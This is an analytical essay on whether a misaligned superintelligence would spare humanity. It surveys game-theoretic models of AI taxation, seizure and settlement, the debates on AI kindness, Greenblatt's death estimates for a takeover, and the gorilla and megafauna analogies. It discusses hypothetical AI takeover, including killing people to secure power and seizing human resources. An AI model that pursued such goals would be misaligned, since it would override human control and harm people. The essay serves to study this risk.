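In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) accepts most of the pessimists' assumptions. His superintelligence gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. He then takes away people's defences one at a time.

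In the easiest case, governments can still punish the AI. It trades honestly if punishing a theft would hurt people less than tolerating it, because the threat of punishment is then credible. In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. It limits how much it takes because people can move their zinc production to a rival that takes less. This works only if people can leave and the rivals don't collude.

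A single dominant AI that nobody could escape might prefer to tax people every year rather than seize everything at once, because people who have lost everything have little reason or ability to keep producing goods such as zinc. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure autocrat has a stake in his subjects' prosperity because he will be taxing them for years.

Let S be what it gains by seizing everything this year, s what it gets in each year after that, and T what it could take in tax every year. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the AI's patience. With δ = 0.8, a tonne of zinc next year is worth as much to it as 0.8 tonnes now, and a tonne the year after is worth 0.64. Adding up all future years, taxing is worth T/(1 − δ) and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI will therefore tax if

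δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The threshold discount factor is then 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.8 would value taxation at 200 and seizure at 140, so it would tax. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would value taxation at 80 and seizure at 110, so it would take everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since a digital system that keeps backups has no natural lifespan. He also warns that some safety proposals could backfire. Some researchers want to give AI short-sighted preferences to make it less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown, but in his model the short-sighted AI is the one that robs people.

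The result depends on s being smaller than T, so that the AI gets less each year after a seizure than it could have collected in tax. That is reasonable if only people can produce the zinc. If the AI can put robots in the mines, s rises. With S and T unchanged, the threshold rises to 0.80 when s is 25 and to 0.92 when s is 35. When s reaches 40, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

If machines are good enough that s is 60, the formula gives a threshold of 1.5, which no AI's discount factor can reach. Seizure gives the AI 100 units in the first year and 60 in every later year, while taxation gives it 40 every year. Patience now makes things worse for people because it increases the AI's gain from seizure. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI gains 80 units more from seizure than from taxation, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it gains 240 more.

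Thompson defends the assumption by appealing to comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but its processing power would have more valuable uses, such as interstellar engineering, so it would leave the zinc to people. But the AI wouldn't have to use its best processors. It could build a simple mining machine that is no good at interstellar engineering either. The choice would then depend on whether running such a machine takes more resources than keeping a person, and horse owners faced the same question about their horses. The comparison must also include whatever the AI could make with the land and energy that people use.

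In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI gets only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. If the trade would be worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people would be worth 30, it will pay as long as it values the delayed delivery at 60% or more of an immediate one. But this strategy works only if the AI wants something people have yet to make, so it doesn't protect them from an AI that wants their land.

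Even where the model predicts that humans survive, it doesn't predict that they stay free. Thompson says an AI that enslaved people would follow the same logic as one that taxed them, and would provide healthcare and education if these raised output enough. He argues against extermination, but almost entirely concedes that humans would lose control. His argument is convincing while AI depends on human work, but gets weaker as robots improve.

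### Settlements and legal rights

Fighting destroys lives and resources, so two rational sides should usually prefer a deal that leaves both better off than a war would. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, applies this argument to humans and misaligned AI. He says rational parties go to war when they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other to keep a deal, or want something they can't divide. He sees no good reason to expect any of these between humans and AGI. He puts the chance of misaligned AGI directly causing human extinction at about 5% if transformative AI arrives this century.

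The problem is that the AI would have to offer people very little. Suppose people hold resources worth 20 units to the AI, and killing them would use up 3 units. War would gain it 17, so it would reject any deal that left people with more than 3. Whether people could live on that depends on the actual figures. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would fill roughly 4% of the Earth's land, not counting most of the farmland they need.

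Trust is also harder to establish than Barnett suggests. If the AI keeps getting stronger, it might lose 3 units in a war this year but only 1 unit in a war next year, which would give it a reason to renegotiate the deal. People could try to keep those losses from shrinking by building something that destroys valuable resources if the AI attacks, but they would have to be sure that a system more capable than they are couldn't disable it.

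In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by law. They argue that under present law humans and AGIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

Suppose peace is worth 2 to each side. If one side attacks a peaceful opponent, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 2 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against an attacker. So both attack, and each ends up with 1 instead of the 2 it would have had from peace.

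Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that people and AIs could then make many small, profitable deals over a long time. If these deals are worth an extra 1 unit a year to each side for ten years, the value of lasting peace rises to 12, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 4. The paper also argues that a simple right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little, presumably because it gives neither side anything to earn by keeping the peace.

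The new payoffs don't make peace certain. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by fighting, which gets it 1 unit instead of 0, so peace depends on each side trusting the other. The proposal also works only if people have something worth buying. If the deals bring the AI only 0.1 units a year, peace is worth 3 to it, and attacking is again the better choice. Salib and Goldstein are writing about AI at roughly the human level, and for such systems the idea is quite promising. Those systems would still need people, and courts might be able to restrain them. A superintelligence that could ignore the courts would keep its contracts only while it found them useful.

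### Earth's share of the sunlight

If people had nothing to sell, they would have to hope that the AI spared them anyway. Some optimists argue that it would, because the solar system is so large that Earth would not be worth taking.

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its power. Sunlight spreads evenly in all directions, so at Earth's distance from the Sun, d (about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres), it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R (about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres), blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share of the sunlight is therefore R²/(4d²), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

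Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave Earth its sunlight to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. Similarly, an AI with no interest in people would do slightly better by taking Earth's sunlight too. Yudkowsky adds that if engineers could make an AI care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or around five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The real requirement is much larger because growing food wastes most of the light that reaches the plants, but it is still tiny compared with the Sun's output.

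Yudkowsky aimed the comparison only at people who argue that an AI would spare humans because the solar system is so large. It doesn't show that an AI would have no interest in people, and sparing them would take so small a share of the solar system's resources that even a small regard for them could be enough.

### Whether slight kindness is likely

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that an AI could well have this much regard for people even if its makers failed to align it. By kindness he means only a willingness to use a few resources to help weak creatures that already exist get what they want. He doesn't think this makes a takeover safe, and he thinks one would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

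He starts from humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed. He thinks they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on satisfying the preferences of weaker creatures. Anyone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth must therefore expect it to be at least a million times less kind than people. Human kindness evolved without anyone designing it, so engineers' not knowing how to instil kindness does not show that AI will lack it. And since such a small amount of kindness takes almost no resources, training would put little pressure on an AI to lose it.

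Christiano also sees reasons to expect kindness from AI in particular. Developers train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for behaving kindly. A mind with many different preferences also has a good chance of having some tiny part of them concern the welfare of others.

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track exactly who was related to whom, used empathy to predict each other, and later acquired religions and moral traditions. He expects machine learning to repeat hardly any of this. Christiano replies that if ten separate causes each made humans somewhat kinder, then kindness is easy to produce, and other kinds of minds would probably have causes of their own. This is a good answer to the claim that kindness is a fluke, but a weaker one if AI training happens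 to lack every cause that matters.

Soares objects that caring about people can mean many things, most of which would not leave them alive and well. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a slight interest in people might likewise remake them into something it preferred, or it might grant their wishes without checking whether the wishes would ruin them. Christiano answers that people who want to help someone usually ask first and stop if the person objects, and that you can tell someone doesn't want to be murdered without a complete theory of human welfare.

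The exchange changed Soares's view slightly, and he said he now thought it more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them. Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before humans were very intelligent, while developers will keep training AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness is a disadvantage in that training, the AI will eventually lose it. Christiano doubts that kindness would be a disadvantage.

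Human behaviour is also mixed evidence. People spend money on protecting animals and far more on eating them, so a mind can care about weaker creatures and still do them enormous harm when it has a stronger reason to. Christiano's argument is strongest where humans are not in the AI's way and it has no other use for them. It is a reasonable argument against the claim that extermination is nearly certain, but nobody knows how to measure whether a future AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, or none.

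### A fixed share or one more galaxy

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would set an AI back mainly by slowing its industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. It would give up more by preserving the Earth than by keeping people in shelters, but still probably under a billionth. Storing people as computer simulations of their brains might take about a trillionth.

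A commenter under the notes thinks it is a mistake to treat these fractions as small. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. The commenter likes peaches a hundred times as much as apples, so buys only peaches, and thinks it would be odd to spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

An AI could care slightly about people in two ways. It might count up the galaxies it controls and add a small bonus if humanity survives. If the bonus is worth a thousandth of a galaxy and saving people means giving up a whole one, the AI will let people die, however many galaxies it has left. Or it might set aside a fixed share of its resources for people, as a household might give 1% of its income to charity whether it is rich or poor. If it had a billion galaxies and set aside one billionth of them, it would give up the one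 galaxy people need to survive.

Greenblatt means the second kind of caring. He accepts that an AI might prefer people to survive and still choose the galaxy, but he wouldn't say that such an AI cares enough to give up a billionth of its resources. He thinks people often care in the second way, and that even someone with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another commenter found it bizarre to expect a superintelligence to be so insensitive to scale, because the same habit would damage its other abilities. Greenblatt replied that some of its preferences might not work by adding up matter across the universe.

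His example does show that people distinguish killing those who exist from failing to make the most of empty space. An AI trained on human judgements might pick up that distinction. But his argument works only if the AI keeps it while becoming more capable and reconsidering its own values, and his opponents expect it to fade. A fixed share for people also competes with everything else the AI cares about, which might include beings it likes better than us.

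Greenblatt mentions other reasons an AI that cared slightly about humans might not keep them alive. It might be so impatient that a month's delay matters a lot. Rival AIs might be in an industrial race where any that slowed down would fall too far behind. Or the AI might never get round to protecting humans. People and organisations rarely do a good job of things that matter to them only a billionth as much as everything else.

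### Deaths during a takeover and after it

Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He counts a person as dead if the AI changes them, without their informed consent, in a way they would consider as bad as death. He reached these figures by estimating three causes separately.

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Greenblatt's estimate | Would slight caring prevent it? |
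|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die; 15% chance of extinction | Usually |
| The takeover itself, or the AI's efforts to keep power | About 25% of people die on average and a 5% chance of extinction, if expansion does not cause extinction | Rarely |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance of many deaths; 4% chance of extinction | Rarely |

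For deaths from industrial expansion, he put the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that such a motive would fail at about 20%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and works. He then adjusted for the possibility that the AI cares much more than slightly, or doesn't want to expand quickly. The AI might care about people itself, or it might spare them because someone else would reward it, such as aliens it meets later. Soares thinks the second possibility is too specific to deserve much confidence, and that most of us would consider it death anyway if the AI sold stored copies of us to aliens.

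Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In the discussion under his notes, he gave about a 35% chance that an AI would, by itself, care enough about people to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on them. He also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. His estimates changed this much after some further thought, which suggests he holds them loosely. They are useful mainly because they separate causes that need different remedies.

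An AI that cares slightly about people might still kill most of them during a takeover, because sparing them could lower its chance of winning. If killing people raised that chance by one percentage point, sparing them would mean an expected loss of a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain. That is ten million times the billionth it would lose from a month's delay.

Several commenters think extinction would most likely come from an AI only a little more capable than humanity, because it would still have people to fear. They argue that once it had enough robots to manage without people, killing them with an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Mass killing provokes resistance, and an AI that was steadily gaining influence might do better to wait. His critics reply that coup leaders want a population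 to rule or a country to trade with, and an AI might want neither.

The critics are right about that difference, but Greenblatt's point about resistance doesn't depend on it. Unless the AI was confident of killing nearly everyone at once, it would still have reason to wait. The death toll would depend heavily on how far ahead the AI was. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is weaker, because it would find it harder to secure its victory without killing people. An AI slightly more capable than humanity could therefore kill more people than one so far ahead that it had nothing to fear from them.

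## What human treatment of great apes shows

Humans are far enough ahead of gorillas to have almost nothing to fear from them. Writers on AI often cite the record of what people have done with that advantage when they explain what a superintelligence could mean for us.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the Oxford Martin School's page about the book, Bostrom argues that humans came to dominate other animals because they have cleverer brains, even though other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed people in general intelligence, he argues, our fate would likewise depend on what the machines did.

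Russell's gorilla problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines, according to a definition quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes a passage from *Human Compatible* in which Russell writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the human lineage around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what "we deign to allow".

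Written out in steps, the gorilla analogy is:

1. Humans control what happens to gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
2. People will build machines that are much more intelligent than people.
3. Greater intelligence would give those machines the same kind of control over people.
4. What happens to people would therefore depend on what the machines did.

Humans who depended on machines could fare well or badly, just as a gorilla depends on people whether they are vets or poachers. The argument that this dependence would lead to extinction needs a further premise, that the machines would have goals that conflict with human survival. The history of gorillas can't support that premise, because it is evidence about the goals of humans.

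The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes the extra premise explicit in his "second species" argument. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) warns that AIs could become better than people at the tasks by which people keep control, leaving humanity as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He assumes that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and that these will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals. He also assumes that the goals will be misaligned by default, because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Even if all these assumptions hold, the loss Ngo warns of is humanity's ability to create a worthwhile future, which people could lose without dying.

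### What an analogy can prove

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" is meaningless too. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. This one case is enough to show that a species can dominate another without being better at everything.

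The gorillas' position helps forecast our own only if the causes of theirs would also apply between us and AI. It is at least plausible that whatever made gorillas' fate depend on humans would make ours depend on AI. But whether the dominant party drives the other extinct depends mostly on what it wants, and we have no reason to assume that an AI would want what humans want.

The seven species of non-human great ape (two gorillas, three orangutans, the chimpanzee and the bonobo) all live under the same dominant species, humans, so they are not seven separate trials of what a superior intelligence does. If people have been careless with all of them, we have learned a lot about people but rather little about how other possible minds would behave.

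The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who uses the analogy himself, calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In later remarks quoted by AI Impacts, he says he likes it as an intuition pump. He concludes that if chimpanzees had been able to choose whether to build humans, they should have been careful, and that we should be careful too about building agents more intelligent than ourselves. A single worrying precedent can justify this caution even if it isn't enough to support a probability estimate.

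### How the other great apes have fared

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classes chimpanzees and bonobos as endangered and every species of gorilla and orangutan as critically endangered, the last category before extinction in the wild. *Human-Borne Pathogens*, an article on the diseases that people pass to apes, reports marked declines in all these apes.

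Grauer's gorilla, which lives only in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, numbered about 16,900 before the civil war there. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre et al., 2016) estimated that 3,800 were left. Militias made it very hard to count the survivors, so the estimate was based on records that rangers and local people had kept of where gorillas were living. In Kahuzi-Biega National Park, the gorillas' stronghold, numbers had fallen by 87%.

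More recent surveys have raised the total. In August 2026 the IUCN released its first assessment of how far eastern gorillas have recovered. A researcher at Senckenberg, a German natural history institute, led the work. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) puts the decline in Grauer's gorilla numbers at roughly 60% over about 20 years, with fewer than 7,000 remaining.

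*Human-Borne Pathogens* gives a loss of more than 80% in 20 years for western gorillas, or nearly 8% a year, which may be too high. *Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem*, a study in Tanzania, cites annual declines of 2% to 7% for great apes around the world and found a decline of 2.4% a year in its own area. A population halves in 34 years if it shrinks by 2% a year, and in less than ten years if it shrinks by 7%.

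Estimates for chimpanzees vary even more. *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives about a million at the start of the twentieth century and between 172,000 and 300,000 today, but the figures for the four subspecies in *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* add up to between 380,000 and 458,000. These estimates imply that the species has lost between 54% and 83% of its numbers, though the starting figure can only be rough.

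Western chimpanzees declined especially steeply. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* reports that their numbers fell by 80% between 1990 and 2014, to about 52,800, and that they have disappeared from three of the eleven countries where they used to live. More than a tenth of the survivors live in areas governments have set aside for large infrastructure projects.

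Bonobos live only in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and their number is uncertain. Re:wild's *The world’s 25 most endangered primates 2023–2025* lists all six orangutan species and subspecies as critically endangered, the highest category of threat.

### Harm without hostility

Hardly any of this happened because people wanted to get rid of apes. *Status of Apes*, a chapter in a series of reports on ape conservation, ranks industrial farming, dams, roads, logging and mining among the greatest threats to their survival. When a mining company clears forest for a road and camp, the clearing usually does less damage than what follows. People move to the area for work, and hunters use the road to reach forest that used to be too remote. Apes and people also meet more often, which spreads disease. The chapter calls these effects "by-products" and says that project managers typically try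 to leave them to the regional government. As a result, nobody involved may see it as their job to prevent the most serious harm.

Some of these projects have admirable aims. A government that wants to replace fossil fuels may build dams that flood forest, and wind turbine makers need nickel, some of which comes from ape habitat. Such a government would be pursuing a good goal that leaves out the apes, which is close to what Russell fears from a machine with a fixed objective.

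Hunters kill apes on purpose. Hunting is a major threat in West and Central Africa because local people depend on wild meat, according to *Population Status of Pan troglodytes verus in Lagoas de Cufada Natural Park*. During the Congolese war, armed groups in mining camps lived on wild meat, including gorillas. Some hunters also sell trophies or live apes as pets. All of these hunters want something from the ape or its body, and would be worse off if apes went extinct.

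People can harm gorillas without meaning to. Gorillas can catch respiratory infections from people who come close to them, including tourists who admire them.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) makes a similar point with pigs, which people keep in cramped cages because they like bacon, without any wish to enslave the species. It also suggests that a wider gap in intelligence may make the superior party more indifferent. Our treatment of great apes can't test that idea, because the gap between their intelligence and ours is broadly similar for all of them.

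The history of great apes illustrates only one of an AI's possible motives for harming humans, the wish for resources. Gorillas could never shut down a mine or build a competitor to humanity, so people had no strategic reason to attack them preemptively. An AI that humans could still stop would have such a reason, so the gorilla analogy understates the danger in that case.

### The recovery of the mountain gorilla

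Mountain gorillas live in two small areas, the Virunga volcanoes on the borders of Congo, Rwanda and Uganda, and the Bwindi forest in Uganda. Fewer than 620 remained in the 1980s. Discover Wildlife's *Mountain gorillas no longer Critically Endangered* gives an estimate of 680 for 2008, and TRT World's *Endangered mountain gorilla population recovers to over 1,000* gives 786 for 2010. The latest complete figure is 1,063, the sum of 604 from a 2015 census of the Virungas and 459 from a 2018 census of Bwindi.

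Officials announced this figure again in the autumn of 2026, and allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) compares it with about 300 in 1990. The 1990 figure is far below the other estimates and may cover only one of the two areas. But the population has grown and still seems to be growing. A Ugandan wildlife official said preliminary results from a new census show a further increase, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

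The IUCN moved the mountain gorilla from critically endangered to endangered in 2018, crediting anti-poaching patrols and veterinary care (Fortune, 2018). Money from gorilla trekking also helped. Trekking brings in a significant share of Uganda's tourism revenue, and nearby communities receive part of it. An official told Xinhua that this encourages people to see gorillas more as a livelihood and less as a threat.

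The contrast between mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas is the best evidence from the apes for dependence on humans. The two are subspecies of the same species, and nobody attributes their different fortunes to a difference in brains. Mountain gorillas grew in number while Grauer's gorillas declined by more than half, largely because three governments and several charities guarded the mountain gorillas while armed groups hunted Grauer's. Even Grauer's gorillas stayed roughly stable in number in a few places, such as the Oku Community Reserve, where local people manage the forest. Grauer's gorillas are still several times as numerous as mountain gorillas, but the Red List rates them as being in greater danger. Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species* explains that the list measures the risk of extinction, not rarity.

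Mountain gorillas are safer than they were forty years ago, but their recovery has depended entirely on human decisions, over which they still have no influence. TRT World notes that they attract tourists partly because they are so rare, and that Congo had invited oil companies to drill in Virunga even as gorilla numbers rose. The IUCN gives the subspecies a recovery score of 25%, where 100% would mean a full recovery across its natural range. Senckenberg warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped.

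### "Intelligence" without a definition

In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, a September 2026 essay for his newsletter, Mike Brock complains that people who use the gorilla analogy rarely explain what they mean by intelligence. He describes how the word's meaning shifts as they argue. They call a machine that does better at some tasks "generally smarter", then assume that a generally smarter machine can choose its own future. By the time they mention extinction, they have combined several separate claims under the word "smarter".

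Researchers define intelligence differently. François Chollet, who designs tests for AI, proposes measuring it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Bostrom uses the word to mean, roughly, the ability to find effective ways to achieve a goal. A system could do well by one standard and badly by the other, and Brock argues that neither measures whether it has interests of its own. He wants anyone who uses the ape analogy to identify what the machine could accomplish, and then explain how that ability would give it power over people who might resist.

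Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, partly agrees. He rejects a single scale of intelligence for machines, since a search engine remembers very well but can't plan, while a chess program plans very well but can't remember. He doesn't expect AI to overtake people at a single moment. But he does define power, as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Ngo's version also avoids any general ranking, because it concerns only the tasks by which people maintain control.

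The analogy can therefore be made without the word "intelligence". If machines were much better than people at science, engineering, strategy, persuasion and organising large groups, people would probably depend on what the machines did. This version is clearer but requires more evidence. AI Impacts points out that a calculator is better than anyone at sums, yet this has not given calculators power over people. The argument also still needs the account Brock asks for of how ability becomes power, because being able to design a factory doesn't give a machine ownership of one.

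His objection weakens the claim of dependence, and therefore the claim of extinction, because an AI without power over us could not wipe us out. The objection is strongest against loose claims about any system that beats people on a set of tests, and much weaker against the case of a superintelligence, which by definition is far better than people at nearly everything.

The science writer Michael Shermer, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), says that most prophecies of AI doom rest on a "false analogy between human nature and computer nature", because humans have emotions and computers don't. The survey answers that a machine could wipe out humanity simply because it had calculated that this was efficient, much as a company can destroy a forest without any feelings about the chimpanzees in it. The survey also argues that a mind with an unfamiliar design would be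 harder to predict and therefore more worrying. That is true, but the unpredictability also makes it harder to be confident that the machine would kill us.

### Culture and cooperation

An unarmed person alone could not overpower a gorilla. Many researchers, perhaps most famously the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, think humans owe their success less to individual brainpower than to knowledge that they share and build up over generations. *Limits to Learning* applies this idea to AGI. What an animal learns is usually lost when it dies, but people copy one another, so knowledge outlives its discoverer. Culture has even changed the human body, for instance by reducing our need for strong muscles once we had tools. If people gained power over gorillas through shared knowledge, a machine would not gain power over people just by having a better brain.

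Carlsmith replies that AIs could also form groups and use and invent technology. They have some advantages in doing so, because engineers can copy and edit software much more easily than brains, and programs can share information more easily than people can. Ngo already allows for the objection by attributing human control to complex societies and advanced technology. An AI that learns from human writing also starts with much of the culture that took us thousands of years to accumulate.

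This reply works for large numbers of AIs that cooperate. But gorillas also had no civilisation with which to resist ours, while an AI that wanted to dominate would face eight billion people with governments, armies, laboratories and the ability to learn from their mistakes. A single AGI as capable as one very able person would not be nearly as far ahead of humanity as humanity is of gorillas. To get that far ahead, AIs would have to outdo humanity as a whole.

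So the point about culture, like Brock's, counts against dependence itself. It suggests that one machine is less likely to dominate suddenly, and it gives more reason to consider what many AIs could do together, especially if people had already given them much of the work of running factories and governments. Carlsmith adds that even human control over other species has limits.

### Gorillas did not design humans

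Unlike gorillas, people can influence what their successors will want. As Bostrom puts it, "we get to make the first move". Carlsmith considers this a more important weakness in the analogy than doubts about intelligence, because people will control many aspects of how they build AI and how much power they give it.

This objection leaves most of the argument for dependence intact. If people built a superintelligence with exactly the goals they intended, their future would still depend on those goals, though they would have good reason to expect it to go well. They could avoid the dependence only by not building such a machine or not giving it much power, a choice gorillas never had.

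The objection has more force against extinction. Russell, who named the gorilla problem, begins *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016) with gorillas who accidentally created humans and would now probably regret it. He then proposes that people build machines whose only purpose is to realise human values. The machines would start out unsure what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. Such a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. Russell thought that solving the problem was feasible but not easy, so he evidently did not think the gorillas' fate showed what ours would be.

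Pessimists reply that being able to choose a machine's goals does not mean people will choose well. Russell and Ngo doubt that the usual methods can give a machine the right goals. This disagreement is about engineering, so the history of gorillas cannot settle it. The analogy can still illustrate what it is like to live with a more powerful species whose goals one did not choose.

### Humans now protect apes

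People could easily have wiped out the mountain gorilla in the 1980s, but they chose to guard it. They sometimes make real sacrifices for apes. *Status of Apes* records that Nigerian planners rerouted a superhighway around the Cross River National Park, home to some of the last Cross River gorillas. All seven species of great ape survive, and an optimist can reasonably say the analogy predicts that humans would too.

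Human protection of great apes counts against the claim that a dominant species will inevitably exterminate a weaker one. It doesn't show that the apes are independent of humans, since they need protection only because their survival depends on what humans do. It is also limited comfort, because the protection came late and has been uneven. People began to guard mountain gorillas seriously only when few were left, and in the same decades they let western chimpanzees decline by 80%, the equivalent of losing 6.4 billion of the world's eight billion people.

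How well apes fare also depends on why people protect them. Conservationists find it fairly easy to raise money for apes because apes are charismatic and many people care about them. Species that nobody found charming, or that met humans before anyone thought of conservation, often did worse, and mammoths may be an example. Christiano and Soares disagreed about whether an AI would have even a small regard for humans, and human fondness for gorillas is only indirect evidence on that question. An AI might also value humans as a tourism ministry values gorillas. Tourism at Bwindi doesn't require a million gorillas, and an AI with a similar interest in people might be satisfied with a few thousand of us.

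## Other species that humans displaced, and species that coexist

Seven species of great ape are still alive, but counting only those leaves out the species that died out. Southern Asia lost several kinds of orangutan, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024), a review of the large animals that vanished over roughly the last 50,000 years. A fairer sample has to include animals that disappeared long before anyone thought of protecting them.

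### The loss of the large mammals

The biggest land mammals fared much worse than the apes. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammal that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000, a loss of 81%. Elephants, giraffes and the common hippopotamus survived, while mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial died out. Very few species of small animals and plants went extinct in the same period.

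The losses were fairly light where people had evolved. Africa south of the Sahara lost about 5% of its mammal species heavier than 10 kilograms, and southern Asia about 8%. Northern Eurasia lost nearly a quarter, South America more than half, and North America and Australasia about two thirds each.

Researchers have argued about the cause for over 200 years. Some blame the climate. In Aarhus University's summary of their view, the woolly mammoth died out because most of its cold grassland disappeared. A study described by Inverse found that melting ice had turned firm Arctic ground into wetland where mammoths struggled to feed. One of the researchers said the distribution of humans was "almost entirely unrelated to the presence of megafauna" (large animals).

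Svenning and colleagues don't think this explanation extends beyond the Arctic. Of the 134 mammal species over 100 kilograms that died out, very few lived in cold northern regions. Ice ages had also come and gone for about a million years, some harsher than the most recent one, without killing large animals in particular. In eastern North America and Australia, researchers have tracked the decline of big herbivores by counting the spores of fungi that grow on dung. The spores become scarce when the climate was mild or stable.

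The timing fits human arrival much better. Australia lost most of its large animals between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, while New Zealand's giant flightless birds survived until about 600 years ago, soon after people settled there. In the Americas, the losses moved south. According to McMaster University's *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere, researchers find*, mammoths and horses disappeared from Alaska around 13,300 years ago, the large animals of the Clovis period were gone from North America by 12,800 years ago, and giant ground sloths lasted in South America until about 11,600 years ago. The researchers call this a strong circumstantial case that hunting was a major factor and that climate change made its effects worse.

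Svenning and colleagues go further and conclude that climate had little influence. Not everyone accepts this. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* describes evidence that environmental change made some species more vulnerable, and points out that researchers have few direct dates for the extinctions. Archaeologists have not yet found a site in Australia where people killed these animals. It seems safe to say that people were a major cause in most places, but it is less certain that they were nearly the only one.

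Hunting could have wiped out large species without anyone intending it, because large animals breed slowly. Suppose a herd of 1,000 mammoths can grow by 3% a year, or 30 animals, and hunters kill 40. The herd shrinks by only ten in the first year, but at that rate of hunting it will be gone in about 47 years. A herd of 1,000 deer that can grow by 30% a year, or 300 animals, would easily replace the same losses. The process took far longer over whole continents. Kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years, so no hunter there could have watched a species disappear.

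Mammoth hunters, like people who hunt apes, were better off if the species they hunted survived. An AI that wanted people's land or energy would have less reason to stop before people were extinct, though people, unlike mammoths, could organise a response.

Researchers are still unsure why Africa kept so many of its large animals. One hypothesis is that these animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt as human ancestors slowly became better hunters, whereas animals in Australia and the Americas met skilled hunters suddenly. If this is right, how quickly a stronger competitor arrives can matter as much as how strong it is. That would be a reason to prefer slow AI progress to fast, though it is unclear how the animals adapted, and people would have to adapt by other means.

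### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer comparison than mammoths, since they were human, made tools and hunted many of the same animals as our ancestors. They lived in Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* dates their disappearance to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread across the region. Researchers have proposed several causes, more than one of which could be true: small numbers, a changing environment, competition from modern humans, and interbreeding with modern humans until no separate Neanderthal population was left.

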